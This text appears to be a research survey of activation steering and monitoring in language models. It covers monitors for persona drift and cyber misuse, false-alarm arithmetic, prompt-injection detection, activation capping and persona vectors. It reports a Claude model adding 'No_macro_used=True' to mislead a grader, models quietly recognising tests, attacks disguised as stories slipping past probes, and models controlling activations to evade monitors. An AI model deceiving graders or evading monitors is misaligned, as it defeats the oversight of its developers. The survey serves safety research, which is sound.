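Researchers who look for a thinking direction also have to control for how far the reasoning has progressed. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) builds a steering vector from the contrast between quick and slow reasoning. Quick responses averaged about seven steps, so comparing whole quick responses with slow ones would partly compare finished reasoning with unfinished reasoning. The method therefore keeps only the first two steps of each quick response and cuts the matching slow response to a similar length.

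In all these models, the user selects the mode. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) instead trains a model to select it. During training, the model also attempts each problem both directly and with reasoning, and learns from the comparison which mode suits the problem. Such a model would be good to probe at the last prompt token, because no control token would reveal which mode was coming.

### Vectors for kinds of reasoning step

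Within a chain of thought, a model also moves between activities such as recalling a formula, calculating and checking a result. These can all occur in one solution, which avoids the confound in the comparison of deductive, inductive and abductive problems. Jeong and colleagues had already read eight such operations from activations using labels chosen in advance. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, let the categories emerge from the activations and then tried to induce them in base models:

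1. They collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning, on subjects from law to physics, and averaged each thinking model's activations over each sentence.
2. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 50 features instead of the usual thousands. At most three features could be active for a sentence, so each feature worked like a category.
3. A language model read typical sentences from each category and gave it a name, such as "Recalling Standard Equations".
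4. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made it more likely to write what the thinking model had written.
5. In the final test, the base model wrote the solution while the thinking model read along. The thinking model's activations determined when to add a vector and which one.

If the base model then did nearly as well as the thinking model, it must already have been able to carry out the steps, and had lacked only a sense of when to use them. The measure was

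share of gap recovered = (H − B) / (T − B)

where B, H and T are the accuracies of the base model, the steered base model and the thinking model.

The October 2025 version reported that steering 12% of tokens recovered up to 91% of the gap. Most of its thinking models were distilled, meaning they had learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. A revised version from 2026 added four models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which learned by reinforcement learning, writing their own solutions and being rewarded for correct ones. The averages below are from the revised version and cover three sets of maths problems.

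| How the thinking model learned | Models | Average share recovered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 76% | 49.1% to 107.4% |
| Distillation | 4 | 8% | −8.5% to 31.8% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 1 | 20% | 14.3% to 29.1% |

The new results weaken the original title's claim for distilled models. In the October version, steering recovered 56% of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the revised version, it made the same base model slightly worse. Venhoff and colleagues now conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

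Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning models support the account. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while adding the vector for a randomly chosen category recovered 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Adding the right vectors at random points also hurt performance for the smaller model, but still recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one.

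The size of the gap is less certain because the base model was given only the question and a request to answer it, while the thinking models were asked to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 70% on GSM8K under these conditions, but 92.6% in the October version. Other details of the evaluation may also have changed, but a better prompt might have closed much of the gap without any vectors. Comparing the steered model with a well-prompted base model would show how much the vectors add.

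The categories may not all be kinds of reasoning. One model had a category for legal findings, which sounds more like a subject. When a person named 15 categories without seeing the language model's names, eight names matched exactly and six partly. Where the names differed, the person tended to describe the content, such as calculating physical properties, and the language model described a function, such as applying known formulas. Venhoff and colleagues take this comparison as support for their labels, but it doesn't show whether the features track content or function.

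Planning is one of the categories. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, "Step-by-Step Planning" made up 16% to 17% of the points where the researchers steered, and in the 32-billion-parameter model, "Problem Decomposition" made up 14% on GSM8K. Sentences in the planning category introduce the steps that follow, for instance "we need to follow these steps". The model writes this planning out in its text, unlike the latent planning studied with rhymes.

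The accuracy results come from all the vectors together, so they don't show what the planning vector does alone. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, steered behaviours one at a time. On 50 new tasks, its vectors made distilled models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often or less often, and most of these behaviours had distinct directions. Planning could be tested similarly by adding its vector at the start of a problem and checking whether the model follows the plan it announces.

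## Watching for unwanted shifts while a model is in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the prompts and knew which mode each reply was supposed to be in, but the operator of a chat model has neither advantage. To notice that an assistant has started to encourage a user's delusions or help with a burglary, the operator needs a monitor, a program that scores conversations as they happen and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold.

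### From activations to an alarm

A monitor for persona drift could use the Assistant Axis in four steps:

1. As the model writes a reply, the monitor reads the activation of every token at one layer. It could read only the last token of the prompt, like Ashok and May's early-warning probes, but it would then miss a shift that begins halfway through the reply.
2. It projects each activation onto the axis and averages the projections over the turn, s = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, where p₁ to pₙ are the projections of the reply's n tokens.
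3. It compares s with a threshold that the operator has set using other conversations.
4. If s lies too far from the assistant end, it raises an alarm. The operator may then log the turn for review, have a slower system check it, stop the reply or steer the model back.

Lu and colleagues measured drift with this kind of average, but averaging over a long text can obscure a short passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the researchers hid such requests in very long prompts full of computer code, a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of them. Taking the highest value of a running average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.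 The probe they selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

Operators usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic set its detectors to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

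A threshold set on one kind of traffic can flag a different share of sessions on another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult collection. It flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in a similar test set but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A drift monitor could instead flag too many replies. The default assistant lies further from the assistant end of the English axis when it answers in other languages, so a threshold set on English conversations might flag normal replies in Swahili. A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation, in which case no fixed threshold would work.

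### Why most alarms can be false

Unwanted shifts are probably rare, so even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes one million turns and drifts in 1,000 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the drifting turns and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Turns | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
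| Drifting | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Normal | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of turns that drift, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate on normal turns. Because b is so small, f matters much more than c. Catching every drifting turn would raise the share of real alarms only to 9%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A stricter threshold usually misses more drifting turns, however.

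A second check can reduce false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 810 real and about 500 false alarms would remain, so 62% of those would be real. Together, the two checks would catch 81% of the drifting turns. This assumes that the two checks don't tend to make mistakes on the same turns, which may be too optimistic if both respond to the same alarming words.

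Kramár and colleagues built a system of this kind with two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts that score above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the rest. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

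False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each turn had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would contain at least one. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by the share of whole sessions it flags. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. An operator could accept 92% of alarms being false if each alarm only triggered a quick second check, but not if each one ended a conversation.

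### The Assistant Axis as a predictor of harm

An alarm for persona drift is useful only if drift leads to something bad. Lu and colleagues tested whether it does, using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt gave the model one of the 275 roles and the user asked one of ten unrelated questions, which made 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed. They then compared the first reply's position on the axis with the share of second-turn answers that were harmful.

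The correlation between position on the axis and the harm rate was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the harm rate. Much of the rest depended on the role. An angel and a demon were at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, not whether the new character is malicious. Persona vectors, which are directions for particular traits, might distinguish malicious characters from harmless ones.

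Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. The axis might therefore work better for choosing which conversations to leave out of closer review than for identifying dangerous ones. Even this use needs more testing, because the roles came from system prompts, and a model that drifts over 30 turns with a distressed user may behave differently from one told to play a hermit.

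Lu and colleagues did not compare the axis with a text-only baseline. A classifier that detected the word "demon" in the system prompt could probably have predicted harm better than the axis did. In their longer conversations, the user's latest message alone accounted for more than half of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so a monitor that used only the messages might capture much of the same information.

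### A feature that marks misaligned models

Monitoring can also apply to a whole model after further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI looked for internal signs of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after this training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

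The strongest of these was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the result is less impressive because the researchers had used some of the same models to select the feature. The feature was also more active in a model that had been trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the misalignment test.

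Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. They suggest using such features as an early warning.

The meaning of the warning is less clear. The model trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned, though other models trained on more bad data did. The feature may have detected rare misbehaviour that 44 prompts were too few to reveal, or a change too small ever to affect the model's answers. Sampling many more replies from the 5% model could help distinguish these possibilities.

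The feature would be harder to use on individual conversations than on training runs. A developer who checks a few training runs can average over many prompts and examine each warning by hand, so false alarms matter less than in live traffic. The feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, so it might flag villains in users' stories as well as real shifts.

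### Comparing activations with simpler signals

An operator can read the conversation and see the probability the model assigned to each word. Monitoring activations as well is worthwhile only if they add information to these signals. Researchers have most often tested this by trying to predict whether an answer is correct, and using activations has usually improved the predictions only slightly.

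*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception, but it compares the internal direction with only one output signal. Armstrong and colleagues computed the direction from 50 questions with correct and incorrect answers. On science questions, choosing the option furthest along this direction gave up to 32 percentage points more correct answers than choosing the option whose words the model assigned the highest probability. The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, and a monitor would have to read free-form answers like these. Using the direction to choose among five of the model's answers gave 35.3% correct, slightly less than the 36.0% from greedy decoding. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to format, because the written answers looked different from the short ones used to compute the direction.

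*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations improved an error detector that already used several output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were at most 0.004, partly because the output signals left little room for improvement.

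Correctness may be an unfair test for response modes, though. Kazei found that activations in Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, compared with 7.4 points for refusal. Kazei argues that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain something that produces the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model might not represent.

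In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found that activations had only a modest advantage in predicting a model's own behaviour, although by this argument they should predict it well. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and used probes at the last prompt token to predict which of these ingredients a recipe would leave out.

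| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best probe | 83.8% |
| The model's own answer about which ingredients it would use | 87.8% |

Almost all of the probe's advantage over guessing came from soy sauce and sugar. That advantage may even have come from the dish rather than the constraint, since a model can predict that a dessert won't need soy sauce.

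The probe results also fit poorly with the training results. Only 19% of the recipes in the probe test omitted garlic, so at most 19% could have been free of all five ingredients. But Agarwal reports that the trained models wrote fully compliant recipes for more than 90% of dishes. The probe therefore seems to have been tested on a model that hadn't learned the constraint well, or hadn't received the training at all.

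### Attacks that are present and attacks that work

A monitor can also perform well while detecting the wrong thing. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in outside text, such as an email, so that a model asked to summarise the email obeys the instruction instead. The operator mainly wants to know when the model changes its behaviour, but the monitor may respond to the suspicious text whether or not the attack works.

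Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated these cases. They tested five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts used the same template as the attacks, so that the attacks could not be identified by their format. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

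| Internal signal | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance of outside text to system instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related words promoted by the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
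| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Over all attacks on Qwen, the attention signal and the presence probe performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.793. But the attention signal was much better at detecting successful attacks, which a monitor for unwanted shifts would need to do. This makes sense, because a model can follow the hidden instruction only if it uses that part of the text when it writes the reply. The presence probe was better at detecting attacks that Qwen ignored.

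The exposure probe also did better on successful attacks, even though it learned only whether the model had come across an injection, so what each probe was trained to detect doesn't fully explain the result. Gupta and Tembey report no text-only baseline, so their results help in choosing between internal signals but don't show that any of them works better than reading the prompt.

### Asking the model

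In Agarwal's test, the most accurate method was to ask the model, "what ingredients would you personally use?" This question prompts the model to rehearse the task more than to report on itself. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would avoid, the models trained by imitation named 0.16 of the five on average and those trained by reward named 0.07, down from 0.48 before training. A model can therefore predict what it will do without being able to state the rule it follows. The prediction may be enough for a monitor, but asking requires an extra reply each time, and a model that has drifted into a dishonest character may not answer truthfully.

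In Anthropic's 2025 introspection experiments, Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can distinguish words it meant to write from words someone else put in its reply. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the start of a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word a mistake. When Lindsey also added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason.

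The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. This is better evidence of introspection than an accurate prediction. But it also suggests that asking a model whether it meant what it wrote would be a poor way to detect drift. If a model has drifted, the activations before its reply will usually fit what it then writes, so it would presumably say yes. The question seems better suited to detecting text that someone else has inserted. The ability is also unreliable. In related tests, models named a concept added to their activations only some of the time.

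### Probes in use

By 2026, several developers had reported activation probes for large commercial models. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses to detect cyber misuse in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. Alfano and colleagues describe a monitor that the US company Reflection AI built for Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model. They also compare the different developers' designs, including one from OpenAI.

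| Developer | How the probe combines tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average over recent tokens | A turn |
| Google DeepMind | Highest weighted average in a short window | A whole prompt or conversation |
| OpenAI | Weighted average in which older tokens fade | A turn |
| Reflection AI | A memory updated at every token | A single request, action or explanation |

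All four monitor for misuse rather than persona drift, and they often detect a property of the user's request rather than a mode of the model. Reflection AI's probe comes closest to monitoring a mode, because its labels distinguish a harmful request from the model's response to it. If the model refuses, the score should fall again. The probe was better at locating harm when trained with these detailed labels than with one label per session, but the single label worked better for recognising whether a session contained any harm. The probe also detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful assistance.

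In long sessions where models used tools, the Reflection AI probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7% with its threshold set in the same way. This gap does not show that the activations contained information missing from the text, because the probe's training labels came from language models that had read the text. Those models labelled each passage using many questions, while Kimi K3 had only one attempt at each. The probe had also learned from more than a million labelled passages, and Kimi K3 had only a written policy. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

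Other tests suggest that a text classifier might do about as well as a probe. On short, isolated requests, three general-purpose models that read the text did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. In Anthropic's tests, its linear probe stopped more attacks than the smallest text classifier trained for the task and almost as many as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The main advantage of using activations to detect misuse is therefore that the model has already computed them, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model that checks every prompt. Alfano and colleagues found that running their probe on an extra processor reduced output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

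Determined attackers can still get past these probes. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise attacks as stories, their selected probe missed 42% of them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 21%. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam and estimated that their probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, and the attackers hadn't been able to practise against the probe. Models also have some control over their own activations, according to the forum post *internal state control is a general property of llms*, so a monitor that works on ordinary models may not work on one that tries to avoid it.

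### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, but a method Anthropic introduced in May 2026 can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in ordinary English. The second receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy earns a greater reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. After training, the systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

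Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one example from the Mythos system card, the document Anthropic published about the model and its testing, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its written output didn't explain why, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader.

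Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, ordinary testing would not reveal its mode in real use.

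These percentages depend on the counting rule. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description indicated awareness of a test. If each description independently had a 0.35% chance of wrongly indicating awareness, this rule would produce a figure of 16% from errors alone. The low figure for real conversations is evidence against a constant error rate of this size, but errors may be more common when a text looks like an exam. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the figure, which could happen either because the model had recognised the tests or because the descriptions merely reflected how artificial the text looked.

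In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) also ask whether earlier methods of this kind reveal a model's internal processing or only restate its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their accuracy tests too. Their interventions are stronger evidence that the descriptions reflect internal processing. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the change into a steering vector and applied it at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

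The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, especially when a theme recurred at several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text; claims about what the model is planning are much harder to verify. They therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods.

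The descriptions can still help an investigator. In one exercise, an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them, even with other tools for examining activations. But the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript. For live monitoring, it would make more sense to run a probe that needs little compute on every turn and generate descriptions only for a small number of alarms.

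## Steering a model to keep it in the intended mode

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator could steer the model back to the intended mode. Steering can switch some modes, as it did for refusing and for asking the user a question. But constant steering affects every reply, so an operator who wants to preserve a mode should steer only when the model leaves it.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues designed activation capping to act only when a model strays. It sets a floor on the projection onto the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. For an activation x, an axis v of length one and a floor τ, the update is

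x ← x − v · min(x · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the method adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, then min(6 − 5, 0) = 0 and the activation stays the same. Ordinary steering by 3v would have raised the two projections to 5 and 9.

The name is slightly confusing because this "cap" is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for a maximum on a projection, set to suppress something, and "floor" for a minimum, set to add something missing. It applies both to a model's reasoning to discourage the model from earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

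Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the second half of the network. They chose the floor by comparing four percentiles of the projections in a large sample of replies from the assistant and other characters. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving abilities.

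The default assistant's average projection is reportedly close to this floor. That is odd if percentiles count up from the role-play end, because the assistant should then rank near the top. They may count from the other end instead. Either way, if ordinary replies are spread evenly around the assistant's average, the cap will alter about half of them, not just the extreme ones.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that give the model a persona likely to go along with a harmful request, such as an eco-extremist asked how to disrupt businesses. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in relative terms, so between a quarter and just over a third of the answers would still be harmful.

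Performance hardly changed on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for school maths and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used results on these same tests to choose the layers and the floor, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

They also replayed whole conversations with the same user messages and the cap on. In one, a user came to believe a new theory of AI sentience and said their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the cap, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Another user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Uncapped Qwen promised "I will be with you forever", while the capped model remained supportive but suggested contact with others. In a third, uncapped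 Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while capped Llama treated the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

These cases suggest that capping also works on drift that builds up over many turns, which the jailbreak prompts don't test. They also show that a capped model can give better advice without refusing. When a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, the capped model still played the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or declined the harmful requests.

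However, the researchers picked conversations that had gone badly, and a second run might have gone better by chance, even without the cap. Replaying the conversations several times without the cap would show how often that happens. Keeping the user's messages fixed makes the comparison cleaner, but the later messages then respond to things the capped model never wrote.

### Steering only when a condition holds

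The cap uses the same direction to detect a problem and to correct it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used two directions instead. A condition vector separates 4,050 harmful prompts from as many everyday instructions, and a behaviour vector separates typical openings of refusals from openings of compliant answers. In simplified form, the rule is

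if |cos(x, c)| > θ, then x ← x + αv

where c is the condition vector, v is the behaviour vector and θ is a threshold. Once the condition holds, the push applies to everything the model writes afterwards.

An automated search chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, steering began when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. The vector only helps separate two sets of prompts, so a high similarity there does not mean that a prompt is harmful.

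| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

After steering, the models erred more often by refusing too little than by refusing too much, and still failed to refuse 9% to 17% of the harmful prompts. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, which already had safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Steering without a condition made the models refuse harmful and harmless prompts indiscriminately.

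This was a fairly easy test because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both the training and test data, so the condition could have detected Alpaca's style instead of the absence of harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in models that don't rely only on standard attention. Conditional steering of the residual stream was among the methods that either failed to prevent harmful answers or caused too many refusals.

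That study's own trigger added no wrongful refusals, while in one hybrid model over-refusal was 99.0% when the intervention was always on. But the researchers had fitted the trigger not to fire on the same harmless prompts used in this test, and they acknowledge that this makes the test weak.

A gate can prevent a model from refusing safe prompts even if the push is too weak to make it refuse every harmful one. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examined models that refuse less often after software compresses their prompts. A moderate push raised refusals of harmful prompts from 20.4% to 41.9% in Mistral-7B and from 91.0% to 98.1% in Llama 2 7B. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero at every strength with a gate but rose substantially without one, especially in Llama 2.

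Gates can also vary the strength of a push. In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the steering directions fixed and trained a small function at each layer to set the strength from the current activation:

α = w · x + b

x ← x + αv

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, such as funny or serious. Gated steering scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than a constant push, depending on the model. The measure generally combines showing the requested attribute with answering the question.

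Gated steering also lowered scores on knowledge and reasoning tests less than constant steering did. On four such tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with a gated push and 62.3% with a constant one. When the researchers steered both language and behaviour, the average was 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant pushes.

These averages combine refusal with many other attributes, so we can't tell from them whether the models refused too much or too little. The gates are also trained only on examples that display the desired attribute, so they learn how strongly to steer, whereas the condition that Lee and colleagues used determines whether to steer. A safeguard against unwanted shifts would need to determine both.

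*ALTSTEER* (2026) changes the strength as the reply progresses, so that a refusal turns into constructive help. With i for the current token and T for the maximum length, the push towards refusal is

λ(i) = λ₀(1 − √(i/T))

and the push towards an alternative grows by the same proportion. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the first push has half its initial strength and the second has one and a half times its own. This accommodates replies that legitimately combine modes, which a method that holds a model to one mode would not. *GAPS* (2026) narrows the intervention in another way, by changing only those numbers in an activation that carry information about the target concept.

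### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for individual traits, such as sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to extract one for altruism from Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. The model answers the same questions under instructions that call for altruistic or non-altruistic behaviour.
2. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. The researchers keep a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
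3. They average the activations over each answer's tokens and take the difference between the means for the altruistic and non-altruistic answers.

Chen and colleagues used such vectors to detect changes in a model's traits after further training. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether the vectors also respond to different degrees of a trait. A language model wrote system prompts requesting each trait at five levels, and projections onto the vectors rose roughly in line with the level requested. This shows that the vectors track the level requested in a prompt, which a person could also judge by reading it. It is weaker evidence that they predict the model's behavior.

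Removing a trait doesn't necessarily produce the desired mode. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) steered a model against sycophancy to make it disagree when a user's message warranted it. The rate of disagreement in such cases rose only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive disagreement raised the rate to 39%, but also raised unwarranted disagreement from 1% to 5%. Steering toward the desired behaviour may therefore work better than steering away from an unwanted one.

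Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training needs to change the parameters less to fit examples that display it. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three models on data designed to make them sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Without preventative steering, the training raised the trait scores from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait scores with the strongest preventative steering, and the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench with and without it.

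| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait score with prevention | Harmful requests that succeeded, without prevention | With prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
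| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Preventative steering only partly limited the unwanted traits, and it hardly reduced hallucination in Llama. It had a much larger effect on refusal, which it wasn't meant to change. Training on made-up answers seems to weaken refusal by itself, so the steering may mostly have prevented that side effect. This would make sense, because such training rewards a model for answering questions it should decline, and the two kinds of refusal share some mechanisms.

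General knowledge scores varied by about two percentage points at most as the push grew stronger, and the replies stayed coherent. A developer who checked only those measures would have missed the changes in refusal, and adding a single safety test might not have revealed them. For sycophancy in the larger Qwen model, success on HarmBench ended where it began, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

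Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors during generation in models that had no extra training. This brought the trait scores below 6%, although suppressing hallucination at full strength made Llama's replies much less coherent. The two methods are hard to compare because these models had much less of each trait to remove.

### Signals that are easier to read than to steer

To keep a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test, a developer could try to steer it along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment, so that it treats the test like a real conversation. This works only if the direction affects what the model does.

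*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) found directions that separated the two situations with an AUROC of up to 0.86. The signal was more than surface wording, since a separately trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the researchers rewrote the prompts, even though the rewriting cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. But rewriting preserves a prompt's meaning, so the probe could still have relied on the prompt's subject.

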